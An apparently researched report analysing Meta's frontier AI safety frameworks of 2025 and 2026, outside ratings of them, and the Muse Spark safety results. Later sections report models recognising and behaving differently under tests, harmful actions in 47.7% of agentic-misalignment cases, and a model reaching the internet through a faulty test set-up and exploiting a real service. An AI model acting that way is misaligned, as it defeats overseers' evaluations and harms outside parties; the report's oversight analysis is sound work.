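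Meta also scored highest, at 75%, for describing the harms it would not accept. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to a heightened risk of severe harm without defining those terms. On halting development, Meta shared the highest score, 50%, with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Stelling and colleagues liked Meta's clear promise to stop if mitigations failed, but marked it down partly because the promise depended on the phrase "uniquely enable".

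Another strength was that Meta alone had committed to looking for new kinds of risk after release and adding them to its assessments. But the commitment was fairly loose. Meta promised "periodic" exercises without saying how often, and otherwise required one only when a model could carry out an entire threat scenario, though a model might be quite dangerous before then.

Governance was Meta's weakest area, and it came ninth of the 12. Meta had a reasonably clear procedure for deciding whether to release a model, but left the final decision to an unnamed "leadership team". Its framework provided for no senior risk officer, no internal audit of AI risk management and no board oversight.

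Meta also said little about what its safeguards had to achieve, and scored 10% on this criterion. It aimed to reduce the risk from high-risk models to "moderate", a level that Stelling and colleagues said it had not defined. That criticism is slightly harsh, since "moderate" means no significant uplift, but the target is still vague. A measurable target might be that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round a model's refusals succeed. No company scored above 10% for such numerical targets.

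Meta considered the science of evaluation too immature for fixed numbers, but Stelling and colleagues thought it should still publish the tests and thresholds it was using, even if these were only cautious estimates. This seems right, because provisional numbers would let outsiders see when Meta changed its standards, and Meta could explain why.

The study also found that Meta promised to test its safeguards against attacks, such as attempts to trick a model into ignoring them, only for models it was *not* considering for external release. This is a problem for open-weight models, which outsiders can attack much more freely.

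Vague promises are also hard to enforce. In February 2025, the Center for AI Policy complained that nothing in the United States required Meta to follow its own framework. California has since passed SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear, and it would be difficult to prove that Meta had failed to reduce a risk to "moderate" levels.

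### What other companies' frameworks included

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the same 12 policies without scoring them. The detailed notes in SaferAI's study show that Meta had left out three elements that several of the other companies had included.

Meta's framework did not cover loss of control or AI systems that automate AI research, which could make models more capable very quickly. Amazon, Google DeepMind, Magic, OpenAI and xAI each covered at least one of these risks. Meta mentioned automated research only as something that might make a model more capable after testing. Its four criteria for including a harm may have ruled these risks out, but Meta did not say which criterion they failed. OpenAI used very similar criteria and included AI self-improvement.

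Meta also set no timetable for testing. Magic committed to quarterly evaluations, Microsoft to new ones at least every six months, and Naver to one every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Meta said only that it typically repeated its tests as a model neared or completed training. Regular testing matters because better software tools can make a model more capable after its release, although Meta promised that its tests would account for the tools available to attackers.

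The third missing element was a protected way for staff to report that the company was breaking its own rules. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI described one. With no outside audit either, employees would be among the few who could tell whether Meta had followed its framework.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on their conduct as well as their policies. Its first index gave Meta an F, as Tom's Guide reported in *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* in December 2024, two months before the framework appeared. Meta's grade rose to a D in the summer 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index* and stayed there in the winter 2025 edition. The framework probably helped, but the institute had also reduced the number of indicators from 42 to 34 by the summer, so the grades are not strictly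 comparable.

For the winter edition, the institute collected evidence on eight companies, using 35 indicators in six domains. Eight outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They used absolute standards and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

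Meta came sixth with a score of 1.10, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. Anthropic led with 2.67, a C+. Meta's best grade was a D+ for its safety framework, and its worst was an F for existential safety, where no company did better than a D. The institute had considered removing Meta because it no longer offered one of the most capable models, but kept it in for another edition because it was investing in research towards superintelligence.

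The Future of Life Institute found that Meta was the only company with outcome-based thresholds, but that it had set the trigger for mitigation too high. That criticism fits the earlier complaints about the cyber thresholds and the phrase "uniquely enable". The institute also thought it unclear who had authority to make decisions, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found this weakness in some companies' frameworks. It urged Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights.

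Some of Meta's low marks had little to do with the framework. It came last for information sharing, largely because its leaders had publicly dismissed existential risk and it had lobbied against several AI laws. Meta also lost marks for not answering the institute's survey, which five of the eight companies completed. The institute also graded companies on whether they had endorsed its call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. A company could reasonably reject that proposal and still manage its models carefully, so the overall grade partly reflects agreement with the institute's views.

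### Why the rankings disagree

Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study but well behind it elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch gave Meta only 5%:

| Assessment | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues: written framework | 21% | 20% |
| Future of Life Institute: safety framework | D+ (1.62) | C+ (2.45) |
| Future of Life Institute: overall | D (1.10) | C (2.08) |
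| AI Lab Watch: overall | 5% | 20% |

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what each assessment covers. They scored only the written frameworks, and Meta's contained firmer promises about risk modelling and monitoring, whereas Google DeepMind often said it "may" do something. The other two assessments also covered evidence such as safety research and the documents companies publish about their models.

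Their method cannot determine whether a company keeps its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model's capabilities and safety tests, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. A company might also take precautions that it does not publish. Meta's exact position is not very meaningful either, since it led Google DeepMind by only one percentage point, and an appendix to the same study puts Meta's overall score at 22%. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the company immediately above Meta.

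But a difference in coverage does not explain everything, because the Future of Life Institute's experts also preferred Google DeepMind's framework when they graded the frameworks separately, using SaferAI's indicators but their own scoring. They judged that Meta had set its trigger too high, which may account for part of the gap. A company scores higher under SaferAI's criteria if it states a threshold clearly, but Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria cannot be used to tell whether the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

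## The April 2026 replacement and what reviewers made of it

Meta replaced the Frontier AI Framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework on 7 April 2026, a day before it released Muse Spark, a new model whose weights it did not publish. The new framework covers more dangers and makes it easier to classify a model as dangerous, but Meta no longer states outright that it will stop developing such a model. The Future of Life Institute soon counted Meta among four companies that had weakened their promises to pause.

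### Meta's change of course

In July 2025, Joel Kaplan, who had already called a draft of the EU code of practice unworkable, announced that Meta would not sign the finished version. He objected to legal uncertainties and to measures that he thought went beyond the AI Act. Meta still had to obey the Act, since the code was only one way to show compliance. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to found a start-up. By the time India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, Meta had lost both men who had argued its case at Bletchley Park.

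Muse Spark also broke with the policy they had defended. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes a model that can use tools and coordinate several AI agents, and *Life After Llama*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, calls it a closed alternative to Llama. People could use it through the Meta AI assistant but could not download it, and at first outside developers could not build on it either. This made it an easier first case for the new framework than another Llama would have been, because Meta could monitor the model's users and change its safeguards after release.

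### From "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

The framework keeps the three risk levels of 2025 but changes what follows from them:

| Risk level | 2025 response | 2026 response | What now puts a model at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations | Further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
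| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy | The model has relevant capabilities but could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario |

According to its change log, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" as the main standard for high and critical risk. A model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it, which is easier to meet than the old standard. The change largely answers the complaint that Meta could excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's, since two models can both be material factors in the same kind of attack.

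The difference is smaller than it looks in the log, however. In 2025, a model was already high-risk if it gave significant uplift, which is similar to being a material factor. "Uniquely enable" also remains in the deployment part of the critical definition. The part about development is new, and covers harm that could occur before any release, for example if someone stole the weights. Read literally, it could make almost every high-risk model critical, since theft is always possible. Meta presumably considers how likely a theft is, but it gives no figure.

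Meta's planned response to critical and high-risk models has softened more in wording than in substance. The 2025 framework already allowed Meta to go ahead with such a model once it had reduced the risk enough. In the 2026 replacement, Meta acknowledges that the security a critical model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", so in practice a critical model would still lead to a pause.

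But Meta removed its 2025 promise that if it could not mitigate a critical risk, "we will stop development". The matching sentence in 2026 refers only to the measures in the table, which allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Elsewhere, Meta defines this more strictly as moderate or lower risk. The new framework is stricter about which models count as dangerous, but it gives outsiders a less definite promise to hold Meta to.

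### Loss of control and who decides

Reviewers had criticised Meta for leaving out loss of control and automated AI research, and the new framework covers both. For loss of control, Meta chose to focus on two safeguards, the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and the ability to monitor it in operation. Their failure could lead to many different disasters, which Meta did not try to list in full. A model might undermine evaluation by speeding up AI research until testing could not keep pace, or by behaving differently when it recognised a test.

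Meta starts with fairly simple tests of the relevant abilities and moves on to more realistic ones if the model does well. It also measures how inclined a model is to deceive or misbehave, because a model may never use an ability it has. Some other dangers, including nuclear weapons, AI-controlled drones and AI systems that escape containment, remain research topics without thresholds. Meta has not set a threshold for nuclear weapons because it considers getting the materials the main obstacle, and a model cannot supply them.

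The new framework replaces the unnamed "leadership team" of 2025 with two named posts, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. This addresses one of the most common complaints about the old framework, but the director works under the Chief AI Officer, who has to approve each deployment. Meta has also promised confidential reporting channels and protection from retaliation for staff who report a breach. These reports ultimately go to an internal governance team and the same two officials, which is awkward if a report concerns one of the officials' decisions. The framework still has no outside audit or fixed timetable for testing.

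Meta improved most on transparency. It promised a preparedness report for every frontier model release, covering test results, safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. It must update the report after a major incident, or if it later publishes the weights of a closed model. It also promised to assess the risks of using models inside the company and, "as appropriate", to send summaries to the authorities.

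### The software-flaw example under the new rules

In the earlier example, Meta plans to publish the weights of a programming model and tests it for Cyber 2, the danger of automated attacks on unknown software flaws. Meta's testers begin with simple security challenges, such as gaining access to a single vulnerable machine. If the model solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, with ten attempts at each, its risk is moderate or lower and Meta can publish it.

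The bar is lower than it looks. A model with a 13% chance of success at each independent attempt has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). Real attempts at the same puzzle are not fully independent, so this is only a rough guide. A low bar is appropriate here because the test is meant to rule out danger.

A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally high-risk, and Meta must finish harder tests before deploying it as planned. For Cyber 2, these tests involve real software. Meta's example of a high-risk result is working code that exploits a critical flaw in a popular program.

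This leaves some doubt about how to classify a model that finds flaws very quickly but needs a person to write the attack. In 2025 such a model counted as high-risk because it gave significant uplift. It would surely count as a material factor in an attack now, but it would not produce the working exploit in Meta's example. The general definition should presumably take priority over the example, though Meta could make this clearer.

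If the model writes working attacks, Meta has to reduce the risk to moderate before deploying it. For an open release, testers must now consider attackers who can retrain the model, which was not required in 2025. Ordinary refusal training would probably not survive retraining, so Meta would have to find a stronger safeguard or keep the weights private. It could then run the model as a monitored service, or give software makers early access so they could fix their products.

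The risk rating changes most if a rival has already released an equally capable model. Under the old rules, Meta's model might no longer have counted as uniquely enabling an attack. The new scenario compares the cost and speed of an attack with what would be feasible without any frontier AI, so the rival's release should make no difference and the model should remain high-risk. But Meta still defines an uplift study as one that gives the control group existing AI models, which could make its own model look less dangerous than it is.

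If no safeguard works, Meta cannot deploy the model. If the model would uniquely enable an attack, it also counts as critical and Meta cannot continue developing it, which matches the Seoul promise not to proceed when a company cannot keep risk below its threshold. But if a rival's model can do the same, Meta's may count as critical only if development itself creates a serious danger, such as theft. Otherwise Meta could keep developing a model it could never safely release. This is compatible with the Seoul text only if Meta's threshold for intolerable risk is critical rather than high, which the framework leaves open.

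### What the other numbers mean

Meta now counts any model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as frontier AI, the same figure that California uses in SB 53. Performing that many operations would take about 12 days on 100,000 chips that each performed 10¹⁵ a second. But computing power is a rough guide to danger. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said that Muse Spark matched the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing power.

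The other way to qualify as frontier AI therefore probably matters more. A model qualifies if it is reasonably likely to surpass either Meta's existing models or the world's most advanced ones in any of the three risk areas, or to match a model that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards. This largely closes the gap in the 2025 glossary, which excluded a model that only equalled the best available.

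For biology, Meta gives an example based on BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse requests that could help someone develop biological weapons. A model has to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of getting round its safeguards. The 40% threshold seems very low, since a model could fail on up to 60% of those requests and still pass. One unsafe answer is far from a working weapon, and Meta may require more of a more dangerous model. But SaferAI had asked for measurable safeguard targets, and a company can meet that request with a target that is too easy.

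The limits for misbehaviour are lenient as well. Meta's examples are a score of at least 40% on MASK, which measures honesty under pressure, and harmful actions in at most 50% of cases on the Agentic Misalignment test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest MASK score of the four models Meta later compared, but its 44.1% would still have met the limit.

These two limits apply once a model reaches a checkpoint, for example by "consistently" completing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR counts tasks that a model completes half the time, which is a weaker requirement than Meta's, but 27 hours is so far above two that leading models should now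 pass the checkpoint easily.

The easy checkpoint does no harm, because passing it leads only to harder tests. But the decision now rests almost entirely on those tests, which assess, for instance, whether a model can do the research of a senior engineer at Meta. They depend much more on judgement than a two-hour task does.

### The first results

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, 20 days after the model's release. Meta rated the model high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. It could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to a threat scenario, partly because the model was much better than human experts at solving laboratory problems. Meta added refusals and ways to detect persistent misuse, and judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower. The deployed system passed the BioTIER test with 98% safe responses,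 compared with 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

Meta did not fully assess whether Muse Spark could help skilled groups develop new kinds of biological weapon, although it believed the model might pose similar risks there. It postponed that work until a future deployment required it, because only Meta's own products used the model. The delay is hard to reconcile with the framework's aim of estimating the upper limit of a model's risk before mitigation.

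Muse Spark's cyber risk was moderate or lower even without safeguards. The model solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of professional security puzzles, on the first attempt, but completed none of the more realistic attack scenarios. *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the outside testing company Irregular, supports this, reporting that the model handled well-known techniques reliably but could not combine them into a full attack.

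Meta also rated the risk of loss of control as moderate or lower, but on less secure evidence. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. In Meta's own work, the model's output mentioned that it might be being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2% of samples from internal ones. Meta found signs that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, and none of those three measured dangerous capabilities. That is fairly reassuring, although Meta admitted that a sufficiently strategic model could make the whole assessment look credible when it was not.

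Muse Spark also came close to one of Meta's example limits. It took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases on Agentic Misalignment, just under the permitted 50%, while GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Meta considered this acceptable, partly because the model could not yet act as an independent agent in the Meta AI product. Given this result, a 50% limit looks much too high for a model that can act independently.

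The report is still an improvement on the 2025 framework. Meta published results that embarrassed the company, and outsiders can use them to question its thresholds in a way the earlier framework did not allow.

### The July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute published its next index in July, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Meta rose from sixth to fourth with a D+ and a score of 1.32, behind Anthropic on 2.66, OpenAI on 2.28 and Google DeepMind on 2.01. Meta's grade for its safety framework rose from a D+ to a C−, but it still received an F for existential safety.

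Meta's score rose by only 0.22, less than its improvement in rank suggests, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta also answered the institute's survey this time. The reviewers credited it with explaining in more detail how it identifies risks and with paying outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. They counted its loss-of-control provisions among the industry's constructive efforts but judged those efforts as a whole "entirely inadequate".

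Meta received a D+ for information sharing, a grade based partly on the Seoul commitments and the EU code that Meta refused to sign. The institute thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable but said Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute also asked for audits of the framework and for measurable thresholds. Meta had already introduced some numbers, but most were examples it could revise, and "substantially contribute" has no numerical definition.

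The most serious charge was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The charge is fair to Meta's wording, which no longer includes "stop". It is less fair if it implies that the old promise was unconditional, because that promise applied only when Meta could not mitigate the risk. The new rules should still halt development in most such cases.

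Meta had described the change differently in April, saying the update "strengthens the standards and safeguards for our most capable models". That is true of the tests and the reporting, but it omits that Meta dropped its explicit promise to stop. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds a caution about the institute, which has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and whose panel included several researchers who share its concerns. Readers can still check the change in Meta's wording without relying on the institute.

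### Later models

Meta applied the framework to several more models after the institute stopped collecting evidence. Meta's June *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that reasons for longer and uses several agents at once. Meta kept this version at the same risk levels.

The next model, Muse Spark 1.1, was a better test of the new rules. In July, Meta reported in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) that it could no longer rule out high cyber risk before safeguards. The model's first-attempt score on Cybench had jumped to 92.9%, although it still succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts at realistic attack scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher on both, so under the 2025 framework Meta could have argued that its model added little to what attackers already had. Instead, Meta treated the model as high-risk, added safeguards and released it, this time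 to outside developers as well. The rate of harmful actions on the Agentic Misalignment test fell to 1.1%.

The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page records that in August, during a cyber evaluation with Irregular, a Meta model reportedly gained internet access through a misconfigured test environment and exploited a flaw in a real company's service. The immediate cause was the faulty set-up, and there is no need to assume the model was trying to escape. But Meta's framework still treats containment as a subject for future research, and the incident suggests that Meta should set a threshold for it sooner.

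Meta showed some caution in September, when it released Muse Spark 1.3 but held back the most intensive reasoning mode until it had finished further safety tests (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). In October it released Muse Wonder, which it calls a frontier model (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Vals, an independent testing company, ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks (Forlini, *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, 2026). That week, Mark Zuckerberg again rejected a coordinated slowdown among AI companies.

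When Meta released Muse Wonder, it had not said whether it would publish the model's weights, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). If it does, the framework requires an updated preparedness report and tests against attackers who can retrain the model. Meta did not need such tests for Muse Spark because users had no access to that model's weights.
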